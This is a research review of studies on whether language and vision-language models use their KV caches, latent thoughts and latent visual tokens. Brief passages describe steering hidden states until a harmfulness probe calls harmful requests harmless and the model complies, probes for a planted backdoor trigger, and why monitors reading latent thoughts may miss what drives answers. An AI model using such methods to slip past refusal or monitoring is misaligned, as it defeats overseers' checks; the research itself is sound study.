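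### Caches computed in a different context

The most realistic cache corruption is one that developers introduce to save time. A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can process each passage once, store its keys and values, and join the stored caches when a question arrives. Every vector comes from real text, but the model computed each passage's keys and values without access to the passages that now precede it.

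Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on past conversations, encyclopaedia passages and software documentation. They kept only questions that a model got wrong without any passages and right when it processed all the passages together. When the passages were cached separately and the caches were then joined, with the positions corrected, the models got 19% to 100% of these questions wrong.

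The loss depended on which passages surrounded the one with the answer. With excerpts from Thoreau's *Walden*, it ranged from 11% to 92%. Unrelated passages of the same kind as the answer passage usually increased the loss, and on encyclopaedia questions, passages on similar subjects increased it further. With similar passages, 40% to 63% of the replies named something that appeared in another passage but not in the one with the answer, compared with 8% to 40% with unrelated passages.

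Peng and colleagues then replaced some passages' stored keys and values with the ones the model computes when it processes everything together. Restoring every passage except the one that held the answer recovered 41% to 73% of the loss on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, two sets of encyclopaedia questions, and on Gorilla, the software documentation. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, this helped more than restoring only the answer passage.

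Restoring only one of the other passages rarely made a clear difference. Peng and colleagues explain this with a model in which each unrestored passage adds to the odds of failure. If R₀ is the share of questions answered with none of the n passages restored and Rₙ the share with all of them restored, then restoring k should give

1/R_k = (1 − k/n) × 1/R₀ + (k/n) × 1/Rₙ.

Suppose accuracy, R, is 20% with no passages restored and 70% with all of them restored. Restoring half gives 1/R = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.43, or about 3.2, so accuracy should be about 31%, only about a fifth of the way from 20% to 70%. In tests that restored 16 passages, this formula matched the measured accuracy in all six combinations of model and encyclopaedia dataset, while a straight line matched in only one.

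Correct entries can also fail to fit the rest of the cache. In seven combinations, Peng and colleagues repaired the answer passage but not the passages before it, either by inserting the entries that normal processing would have produced or by recomputing the passage on top of the flawed cache. Recomputing worked better in all seven, by 13 to 38 percentage points, although the recomputed entries still differed considerably from the normal ones. A key that would receive the most attention in the normal cache can evidently receive less when the model has computed the surrounding keys differently.

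### Does looking real protect a wrong entry?

The results so far suggest that a model tolerates vectors that resemble real ones even when their content is wrong. The model still solved half of canarypwn's maths problems when 30% of the cache came from an unrelated prompt. Real keys also did far less harm than noise with the same cosine similarity to the original keys.

But when Deng and colleagues replaced the keys in all 28 layers with their nearest real neighbours, the model answered no questions correctly. They repeated this in six other models with 6 to 36 layers, including GPT-2 and members of the Pythia family. Five of them got none of 120 questions right, and the sixth got one. The smallest could barely do the task with an intact cache, so its result means little. Moving each key only halfway to its nearest neighbour reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 0.5%.

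Wrong entries can also do harm without replacing anything. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues let the model attend to additional caches alongside its own cache of the passage with the blank. Adding one cache from the full passage raised accuracy to 55.5%, so the model could use content that another run had computed. When they instead added caches from unrelated passages, accuracy fell to 37.5% with one, 15.5% with three and 7.0% with seven, even though all the added vectors were real and undamaged.

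Corrupted entries that look real therefore seem to do less harm mainly when the model can ignore them and still has the correct entries elsewhere. Keys from an unrelated prompt probably score poorly against the queries of a maths problem, so they receive little attention. Keys from a passage about a similar subject score well, and their values then supply a wrong answer. Random keys are harmful because their scores have nothing to do with relevance. The need for correct entries elsewhere would also explain why canarypwn's model dropped to solving 10 problems when an unrelated prompt supplied half the cache, since too much of the correct information was gone.

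How much information a model can lose depends on whether the text repeats it. *Random Attention* (2026) studied reasoning models that save memory by deleting part of the cache as they work. As long as the prompt was kept, deleting random entries from the model's own written reasoning did little harm, and elaborate methods for choosing what to delete did barely better. Losing the prompt did severe harm, and a method that kept only the latest entries, and so none of the prompt, scored as low as 0.09. This is because a chain of reasoning tends to repeat the facts it relies on, while the prompt states each fact once.

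The effect of corruption also depends on the task. When Hossain and colleagues added very strong noise to the keys of one layer, accuracy at judging whether a review is positive fell from 91.0% to 69.5%. On questions that require copying a phrase from a passage, the F1 score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Many words in a review indicate its sentiment, but the phrase to be copied may appear in only one place. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their task, which also depends on finding one phrase, may be unusually sensitive.

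In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped a single bit in a shared part of Qwen3-8B's cache. One kind of flip changed a number's sign, which keeps the vector's length exactly the same, and the other changed the number's size by at most half. Among the answers that changed, almost the same share went from right to wrong under both flips: 60% and 59% on TriviaQA, and about 2% for both on a set of programming tasks. The share was lower for programming because a changed program can still work, while a changed name is usually wrong. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cache itself instead of watching the model's output for signs of damage.

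## Do models that reason in hidden vectors use what those vectors contain?

Models that reason in latent thoughts usually give the same answers to logic puzzles without those thoughts. They do worse on arithmetic without them, but only part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing what the thoughts contain, and how much depends on the model's training.

Most of the evidence concerns Coconut and CODI, which learns from a teacher that reasons in words. Both usually produce six thoughts before answering. The cache holds the keys and values of both the question and the thoughts, so the model can use the thoughts when it answers or bypass them and attend only to the question.

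### Logic puzzles

One way to test for bypassing is to make the model answer early. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. After zero to five latent thoughts, they inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. Two of their datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, ask whether something belongs to a category, given made-up rules such as "every wug is a blicket". The third, GSM8k-Aug, contains arithmetic problems.

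On the two logic datasets, the models that reasoned in hidden vectors almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning before their answers settled.

Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from its training, and its latent thoughts added almost nothing when the model answered. Its GPT-2 version scored 98.0%, against 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately, but only Coconut's training included worked solutions. To remove this advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts, all with the same weights. For Coconut, immediate and latent answers were equally accurate on both logic datasets. For CODI, they were within 0.4 percentage points.

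In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also removed the thoughts on ProsQA. They compared pretrained models fine-tuned with the Coconut method to small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
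| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models lost at most one point, while the models trained from scratch lost between 42 and 81. GPT-2 small also has 12 layers, so depth can't explain the contrast. Some of the loss may come from disruption, though. Guessing between ProsQA's two answers would give about 50%. If the simplified task also offers two answers, a model that scores 13.8% is doing worse than guessing and has probably stopped producing sensible answers.

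Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tracked which category each thought pointed to. In the fine-tuned Coconut model, the final answer already dominated before any latent reasoning. In the model that reasoned in words, the next category on the path dominated until the last step, when the final answer took over. They conclude that the fine-tuned model works out the answer in one pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought. This contradicts Hao and colleagues, who inferred from the same kind of puzzle that Coconut performs a search. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of keeping several paths open.

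### Swapping and steering the thoughts

Removing a model's thoughts doesn't show what it does with a wrong one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models on PrOntoQA, with five thoughts each, then swapped thoughts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did the same with written reasoning.

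| Model | Written reasoning, before and after swap | Coconut, before and after swap | Answers changed, written | Answers changed, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

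Coconut's thoughts affected its answers, since swapping them changed up to 23% of the answers. But accuracy hardly changed, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If each thought had carried the solution to its own question, the swap would have lowered accuracy much more.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer the models by altering their reasoning. They trained a probe to detect harmful requests, then shifted hidden states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. They counted a shift as successful if the model then complied. With LLaMA 3 8B, shifting the written reasoning succeeded 50% of the time and shifting the Coconut thoughts succeeded 5% of the time. For LLaMA 2 7B, the rates were 57.9% and 0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B they were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

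Both experiments were poorly suited to showing that models use the content of their hidden vectors. The models learned to produce these vectors on logic puzzles with made-up categories, and may never have learned to put anything useful in them when responding to a history question or a harmful request. The written reasoning was also probably much longer than five tokens, which gives an experimenter more places to intervene.

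Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They changed the answer options so that some choices were right more often than others, and to open questions they added a passage that discussed material related to the answer at length but never stated it. They report that Coconut consistently exploited both. This is less direct evidence about whether the model uses what its thoughts contain, because those thoughts could carry the result of either a shortcut or a proper calculation.

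### Signs of real reasoning in arithmetic

On the arithmetic dataset GSM8k-Aug, however, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found with their early-answer test that every model needed at least some of its thoughts. So they looked for the calculation steps by multiplying each thought by the model's final matrix and listing the ten highest-scoring tokens.

One question was how long it takes to do 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, "30" (3 × 10) ranked first at one step, "40" (8 × 5) at a later step, and their sum, "70", at the end. A search through these ranked lists found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the questions that the models got right. It succeeded less often on the questions they got wrong.

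Searching ten tokens per thought can easily match small numbers by chance. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, used a stricter test that required every intermediate result to be the top token of some thought, in the right order. CODI passed on 38.5% of questions and Coconut on 19.1%. Random values passed on at most 0.3%, and a model with no latent training passed on 3.8% when read at six added pause positions. The thoughts therefore hold intermediate results, though less often than the looser search suggests.

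Showing that a model uses its hidden vectors requires an intervention. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) intervenes on a model solving chains of calculations in which each value depends on the one before. When the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, the model kept only 3.8% of its previously correct answers, although it could still attend to the input numbers. It kept 97% when only the second thought was unblocked, 87% when only the first was, and 28% when only the sixth was. Blocking attention shows that the model needs those positions, but not that it needs their content. To test the content, the researchers corrupted one of the first two input numbers and put the original vectors back at the first three thoughts, which restored much of the lost accuracy.

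Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, tested content against two baselines, a random vector and a thought from another question. They measured how well the model predicts the end of its own answer when a thought replaces the written reasoning. Their score is

R = 1 − (KL with the thought) / (KL with nothing in its place),

where KL is the divergence from the predictions the model makes with the full written reasoning. If KL is 0.8 with nothing there and 0.2 with the thought, R is 0.75, so the thought recovers three quarters of what the text supplied. To pass, a thought has to score closer to 1 than to the random vector's score. If the random vector gets 0.25, the halfway point is 0.625, and 0.75 passes.

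On grade-school maths, CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant that trains each thought on the text of the step it replaces, passed this test and beat both baselines. A third trained method, CoLaR, failed. So did three methods that feed a model mixed or hidden vectors without training it to use them. Those vectors recovered no more than a vector from another question did. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a likely reason in one such method, Soft Thinking, which feeds in an average of word embeddings weighted by the words' probabilities. In QwQ-32B, the mixture was typically about as lopsided as 96% one word and 4% another, and the model processed it almost exactly as it would have processed the dominant word alone.

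Seddik and Fard set three more criteria. A thought should discard information that the answer doesn't need, differ between questions with different answers, and reflect uncertainty when the model would give several answers. CODI and SIM-CoT met the last two. None of the six methods met the first, but the test for it may be too hard. It puts the thought into a new prompt and asks the model to state the answer or the question from it, and a model could fail this test even if it uses the thought in its normal place. Seddik and Fard also cite a 2026 audit by Sahoo and colleagues which, like the studies of logic puzzles, found that accuracy didn't change when the model bypassed its thoughts.

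### Compressed steps, and a transplant that changed little

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, claim more broadly that latent thoughts are compressed versions of written reasoning steps. They compared the thoughts with a model's hidden states at the end of each written step. Using a linear formula to predict the hidden states from the thoughts gave a cosine similarity 0.61 higher than comparing the two directly. When they read the thoughts as words, the top token was right 38% of the time.

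Changing the hidden vectors could also steer the model's answers. Moving them one small step in the direction that makes the right answer more likely changed 24.1% of the answers and typically multiplied the right answer's probability by about 2.8.

Other results from the same experiments fit the claim poorly. Deleting every thought changed only 10.7% of the answers. Transplanting all the thoughts from one question into another changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for transplanted written reasoning. Chang and colleagues emphasise that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model towards the other question's answer, against 30.0% for text, and call this a transfer of plans. But about half would do so if transplants only shifted the probabilities at random. The steering result shows that later layers respond to changes in the vector, but the experimenters used the right answer to compute the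 edit, so it doesn't show whether the model's own thoughts normally affect its answers. The deletions suggest that those thoughts seldom do.

Case studies of CODI, including one by Peters and colleagues (2025), give a more specific account, in which the model alternates between computing a value and storing it on a scratchpad for the next calculation. Readable numbers tend to appear at every other thought, which fits this account. If it is right, it would explain why a model needs more thoughts than a calculation has steps.

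### The same patterns without latent thoughts

The patterns used to support the search and scratchpad accounts also appear in models that can't be doing what those accounts describe. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, along with two controls. The pause control uses Hao and colleagues' pause-token design, so nothing feeds back from one step to the next. The mixed-stage control is a Coconut model that gets training examples from other stages 30% of the time.

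On ProsQA, Coconut put growing probability on the categories that lead to the answer, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search. The pause control showed the same pattern without any feedback, while the mixed-stage control showed the reverse despite having feedback. On arithmetic, the pause control's positions matched the steps of the written solution more often than CODI's thoughts did. Coconut and even a model trained only on written reasoning showed a step-by-step alternation like CODI's.

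Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts, or the pauses, at the moment of answering.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On ProsQA, only the mixed-stage control lost more than a fraction of a point. On arithmetic, Coconut lost 28 points and CODI lost 16, while the mixed-stage control gained 8. The control's training probably explains that improvement. It continued to be trained on Coconut's first stage, before any thoughts replace the written steps, so it may go back to written reasoning when its thoughts disappear. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for a model trained to reason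 in words.

A model might use its thoughts when it has them and compute the answer another way when it doesn't, as ordinary models do when they lose a component. Aswal and colleagues tested this by running each model on a question, running it again on a question with a different answer, and overwriting some vectors in the second run with those from the first. On ProsQA, restoring the original thoughts did nothing to bring back the first answer, so the thoughts had no measurable influence even when present. Restoring the vectors at the question's positions had a strong effect. On arithmetic, in Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage control, restoring all the thoughts together brought back more of the original output than restoring the question did. This is good evidence that these models use the content of their thoughts on arithmetic, although the mixed-stage control was more accurate without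 them.

### How an ignored thought can still help

Coconut's 28-point loss on arithmetic overstates how much the content of its thoughts contributes. It scored 7.7% without thoughts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 scored 16.8% after training to answer immediately, so removing the thoughts must have lowered accuracy by more than the loss of their content explains. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Coconut's reasoning when it gets fewer thoughts than its default number.

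Comparing models that were each trained for their own format gives a fairer estimate. The figures below are for GPT-2 small on arithmetic. The first is from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, and the rest are from Aswal and colleagues.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained to answer immediately | 16.8% |
| Trained in stages with pauses, pauses removed | 21.4% |
| Trained in stages with pauses, pauses present | 26.4% |
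| Coconut, with thoughts | 35.7% |
| Written reasoning | 41.9% |

About 5 points seem to come from training in stages, another 5 from having extra positions, and 9 from feeding hidden states back. This division is rough because the first figure comes from a different training run and removing the pauses may itself hurt performance.

Training in stages can help because the model has to learn another way to do each missing step, and it may learn to do the step while processing the question. The benefit is then in the weights, and the latent thoughts become unnecessary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models that could answer in three ways suggest that this can also happen in arithmetic. These models had practised answering without thoughts and lost little by doing so. On GSM8k-Aug, latent thoughts beat immediate answers in only two of the four models, by 0.9 and 5.9 points, and did slightly worse in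 the other two.

Extra positions can help even if their input vectors never vary. Goyal and colleagues proposed pause tokens in 2024, based on the idea that a meaningless token still passes through every layer. The model can gather and process information from the question at that position, and the answer can then attend to the result. But pauses are processed in parallel, so a calculation in a 12-layer model can be at most 12 layers long. Six latent thoughts run one after another, which allows a chain of up to 84 layers. This may be why feeding vectors back into the model helps with arithmetic, where one result often depends on another.

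Random vectors can help too, for a different reason. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports what happens when a prompt includes a few vectors drawn at random, with numbers about the size of those in real word embeddings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in a chat format it had no training for, went from 37.5% to 66.1% on grade-school maths. The explanation on offer is that the odd vectors draw attention early on and make the first few words less predictable, so the model can start down a different path. Their influence then fades. With L random vectors and n real tokens, a head gives the random ones a share of

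w = L / (L + n × e^g),

where g measures how much better the real tokens score. For 10 random vectors and g = 0, the share is 9% when there are 100 real tokens and 1% when there are 1,000.

Random vectors don't help in general. The gain was largest where the prompt format was wrong, and a vector may help there just by moving the model away from a bad start. When random vectors were placed at the start of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's prompt, its accuracy on the same kind of problem fell from 85.8% to 76.3%. Still, when trained vectors raise accuracy, researchers can't attribute the gain to the vectors' content without also testing random ones.

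### Thoughts from a twin question

Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a maths question so that its answer changed too. For example, if Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, he will be 21 in three years, but if Ann is 8, he will be 19. They ran the model on the changed question and inserted the resulting hidden vectors while it worked on the original. If the model uses what those vectors contain, it should give the wrong answer 19. If it relies on the question instead, it should still answer 21.

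They compared Coconut and CODI with PCCoT, which refines all its thoughts in parallel, and with their own method, FLaRe. FLaRe first trains a network to compress written solutions into eight vectors. A second model is given the question and learns to turn random noise into such vectors in small steps, a technique called flow matching. It also learns to answer from the vectors, including imperfect ones it generates itself. A second stage of training then uses new questions and keeps the thoughts that decode to the right answer. All the models in the table are versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

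| Model | Follows the twin's thought | Keeps the original answer | Neither | Follows, where the model solves both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 7.3% | 29.5% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 20.8% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 19.8% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 15.0% | 47.7% | 76.1% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 8.7% | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 99.9% |

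The first three columns cover all 824 pairs and favor written reasoning, because that model was given the correct steps for the twin question while the others had to use their own thoughts, which were often wrong. In nearly all cases where FLaRe gave neither answer, it also failed the twin question when asked directly. The last column avoids this problem by counting only pairs where the model gets both questions right on its own. On those pairs, FLaRe's first stage follows the thought 91% of the time, compared with 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut.

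Since the base model is the same throughout, these differences must come mainly from training. Coconut's figure may be unusually low, though. Ouali and colleagues used Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version, which scored about 36% on arithmetic, while an earlier study reported 45.3% for the same method and base model. That version's accuracy also stayed flat when Ouali and colleagues varied the number of thoughts from 0 to 12. The GPT-2 version that Aswal and colleagues tested relied on its thoughts far more, so knowing that a model is a Coconut model isn't enough to tell whether it uses its thoughts.

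FLaRe also shows that wrong content can hurt accuracy much more than right content helps. After the first stage, the model scored 55.3% with its own thoughts, 47.4% with the average thought, 40.6% with none and 5.9% with another question's. Compared with the average thought, the right content added about 8 points and the wrong content took away more than 40. The second stage, which selected thoughts by whether they led to the right answer, raised accuracy to 59.1%. It also made the model depend less on its thoughts and rely a little more on the question, so it still scored 21.6% with another question's thought. Models that reason about images can depend even less on their latent tokens. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that accuracy changed little when uninformative vectors replaced them.

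### Monitoring latent thoughts

Monitoring a model by reading its thoughts reveals little about why it gave an answer if the model didn't use those thoughts. Ouali and colleagues measured both readability and use on the twin pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate result. In Coconut, the twin's values were readable from the inserted thought in 44.7% of cases, but the answer followed the twin in only 8.9%, so a monitor would often have read a calculation that had no bearing on the answer. In CODI, the values were readable in 24.8% of cases and the answer followed the twin in 40.3%, so a monitor would have missed much of what affected the answer. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Ramjee trained probes that recognised the planted trigger for bad behaviour from a model's first thought with 89.4% accuracy, which could make a useful alarm. But the model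 could also attend to the trigger directly in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour depended on the thoughts. Swapping thoughts between questions would be a sensible check before anyone relies on such a reading as an explanation.

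## Do vision-language models use the content of their latent visual tokens?

Most vision-language models tested so far answer about as well when noise or another image's vectors replace their latent visual tokens. A few do much worse when zeros replace the tokens, even though they don't need the tokens' content. Training can make a model depend on these tokens, but so far this has done little to improve accuracy.

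A vision-language model takes an image as well as text. An encoder turns the image into a long series of vectors, which the transformer processes much like word embeddings. In latent visual reasoning, the model typically generates 6 to 12 hidden vectors before it answers in words. These vectors work like the latent thoughts of text models, except that they are meant to represent an intermediate image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the original.

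If the question is about the colour of a cyclist's helmet, for example, the training data may include a crop of the helmet. The encoder compresses the crop into a few target vectors, called oracle tokens. Training moves the model's latent tokens towards these vectors and also teaches the model to produce the right words.

### Replacing the tokens

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* tests four such models: ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. The table shows their percentage accuracy on VisCoT, a set of image questions with a box around the region that holds the answer. The noise is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its magnitude isn't matched to that of the real tokens.

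| Model | Own tokens | Oracle tokens | Another image's | Noise | Zeros | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 63 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| LVR | 73 | 77 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 78 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, after | 83 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76 | 77 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 |
| Monet, after | 83 | 86 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 |

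Oracle tokens raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and LVR gained slightly more from having no tokens at all. In each of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark tested for significance, at least one replacement was not significantly worse than the model's own tokens. Some replacements did lower accuracy. For example, ILVR lost 2.9 points with zeros, but it gained 1.3 with another image's tokens, so that loss doesn't show that it needed the right content.

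Monet before reinforcement learning is the clearest case. It scored 71% with noise and 41% with zeros, but 78% with no latent tokens. Since it didn't need the tokens, the 35-point drop under zeros must have come from the zeros disrupting the model, not from the loss of what the tokens contained.

Replacing latent tokens with zeros may ruin answers partly through attention. In the three models where researchers measured it, the words generated just after the latent tokens attended more to zeros than to real tokens. The share of attention rose from 0.5% to 2.2% in LanteRn, and from 1.9% to 7.1% in the version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning. But that version of Monet scored 85% with zeros, so extra attention alone doesn't ruin the answer.

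On GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the earlier version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own latent tokens and 69.8% with another image's, but 41.7% with noise in their place, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent tokens. This suggests that it needed vectors like those it normally produces, but didn't use what was specific to the image. The tokens probably held little image-specific information, since Monet's tokens for different VisCoT images had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

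### A model that tolerates noise but not near-zeros

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in Mirage, a model trained to plan routes around obstacles. They tested it after each of its two training stages.

| Latent tokens | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2% | 77.0% |
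| One fixed vector everywhere | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Its own plus noise | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Noise alone | 64.5% | 76.2% |
| Values close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

The noise matched the mean and standard deviation of the real tokens, so its vectors had about the usual magnitude. After stage 2, Mirage therefore seems to need vectors of roughly normal magnitude, but not their content and perhaps not their direction. Of these vision studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model relies on magnitude alone.

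There are two reasons for caution. If Li and colleagues matched the mean separately for each entry of the vector, the noise vectors still pointed partly in the usual direction. They also didn't test intermediate vector lengths, so they can't tell whether performance falls gradually with length or collapses near zero. With near-zero tokens, the model started repeating itself, which suggests general disruption rather than a loss of information about the route.

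Li and colleagues also overwrote all of Monet's tokens with the same vector. Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, and from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K, a similar test. They then wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that the tokens were supposed to capture. The model got 23 of the 30 right when given the image, but when given only the tokens, it did worse than a model guessing from the text of the question.

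CapImagine, a model trained for comparison, describes the intermediate image in words. Altering the description reduced its accuracy on V\* from 85.9% to 22.5%. But the comparison with Monet is uneven, because another language model had rewritten the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, which is a much more targeted attack than using a fixed vector.

### Better-looking tokens and worse answers

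If the model doesn't use its latent tokens, making them more like the target vectors shouldn't help much. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning to train five versions of LVR, with different methods for training the tokens. The two versions whose tokens were closest to their targets, with cosine similarities of about 0.77, scored 57.1% on V\*. The ordinary version, with a cosine similarity of 0.56, scored 70.2%.

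They then corrupted the tokens in three ways, with these effects on V\* accuracy:

| Corruption | Range of changes across the five versions |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | −2.6 to +2.1 points |
| Added noise, three strengths | −2.1 to +4.2 points |
| Tokens from another question | −0.5 to +2.6 points |

V\* has only 191 questions, so the largest loss is five questions and the largest gain is eight. The researchers added the noise to the real tokens instead of replacing them, so the swap is a better test of content, and it did almost no harm.

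A probe gave similar results. It identified the right option 49% to 69% of the time from the hidden state just before the answer, but only 33% to 42% of the time from the latent token fed back into the model. Always choosing option A would have been right 37% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the tokens affects the model's answers by changing its shared weights, even though the tokens themselves have no effect. Coconut's staged training seems to work the same way when it improves a model that doesn't use its thoughts. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the difference between the two probes predicts how much each version relies on its tokens. This claim is less convincing because it rests on five versions whose responses to corruption differ by only a few questions.

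### How the image lets a model bypass its tokens

A vision-language model can attend to the original image instead of its latent tokens, because the image's keys and values stay in the cache. Text models can likewise attend to the question instead of their thoughts. The oracle tokens are a compressed copy of a crop, so they contain nothing that isn't already in the full image. The model can therefore learn to answer correctly from the image and ignore its latent tokens. The part of training that pulls the latent tokens towards their targets doesn't prevent this, because it rewards resemblance whether or not the answer depends on the tokens.

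*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* tests this explanation in three training experiments with LanteRn. The first left the images unchanged. The second masked the relevant region of the image but still computed the oracle tokens from the unmasked crop, so the answer depended on information that only the tokens carried. The third used puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle showed a shape before and after a rotation, and the model had to choose the picture of another shape rotated the same way. Here the oracle tokens came from an image demonstrating the rotation.

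In each experiment, a control model trained with meaningless pause tokens in place of the latent ones.

| Tokens when tested | Ordinary images | Region masked | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle tokens | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Another image's | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Pause tokens (control model) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

On ordinary images, even perfect tokens were no better than pauses, so the model gained nothing by using them. When the tokens carried information that was missing from the image or hard to work out from it, the model learned to depend on them. With noise or zeros in place of the tokens, it scored about 25% on the puzzles, which is what guessing gives.

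But the model couldn't produce useful tokens itself. With its own tokens it scored 33% on the puzzles, no better than the pause model, and those tokens were nearly the same for every puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. So the training data explain why models ignore their tokens, but better data alone didn't make this model more accurate when it had to generate them.

### Swapping in reasoning from a misled model

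Another way to test reliance is to cause a model to answer wrongly, then insert the reasoning from that run into a normal one. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered images too slightly for people to notice easily, or put a few misleading tokens before maths questions. They then swapped the reasoning between the clean and altered versions of each question.

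The table shows percentage accuracy on V\* for the vision models and on grade-school maths for the text models. "Misled" reasoning comes from the altered version.

| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, misled reasoning | Altered question, misled reasoning | Altered question, clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 72.00 | 72.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Monet | 70.00 | 70.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
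| SkiLa | 73.00 | 73.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, written reasoning | 42.00 | 25.00 | 8.00 | 25.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, written reasoning | 70.67 | 35.33 | 32.33 | 70.33 |
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 2.67 | 25.67 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 10.67 | 0.67 | 23.67 |
| PCCoT | 48.33 | 25.00 | 0.33 | 30.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25.33 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

LVR's accuracy depended entirely on whether the image was clean. It also scored 72.00% when its latent tokens were replaced with zeros, and no choice of tokens restored its accuracy on altered images. The result with zeros is stronger evidence that the model bypasses its latent tokens than the result of swapping tokens between clean and altered images, because altering an image barely changes the tokens. For Monet on V\*, the average cosine similarity between tokens from clean and altered images was 0.99.

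Monet dropped from 70% to 62% when its latent tokens were replaced with zeros, which again suggests that zeros can themselves be harmful. LVR lost 4 points on another benchmark, MMStar, with either replacement, so its insensitivity on V\* may not extend to every task.

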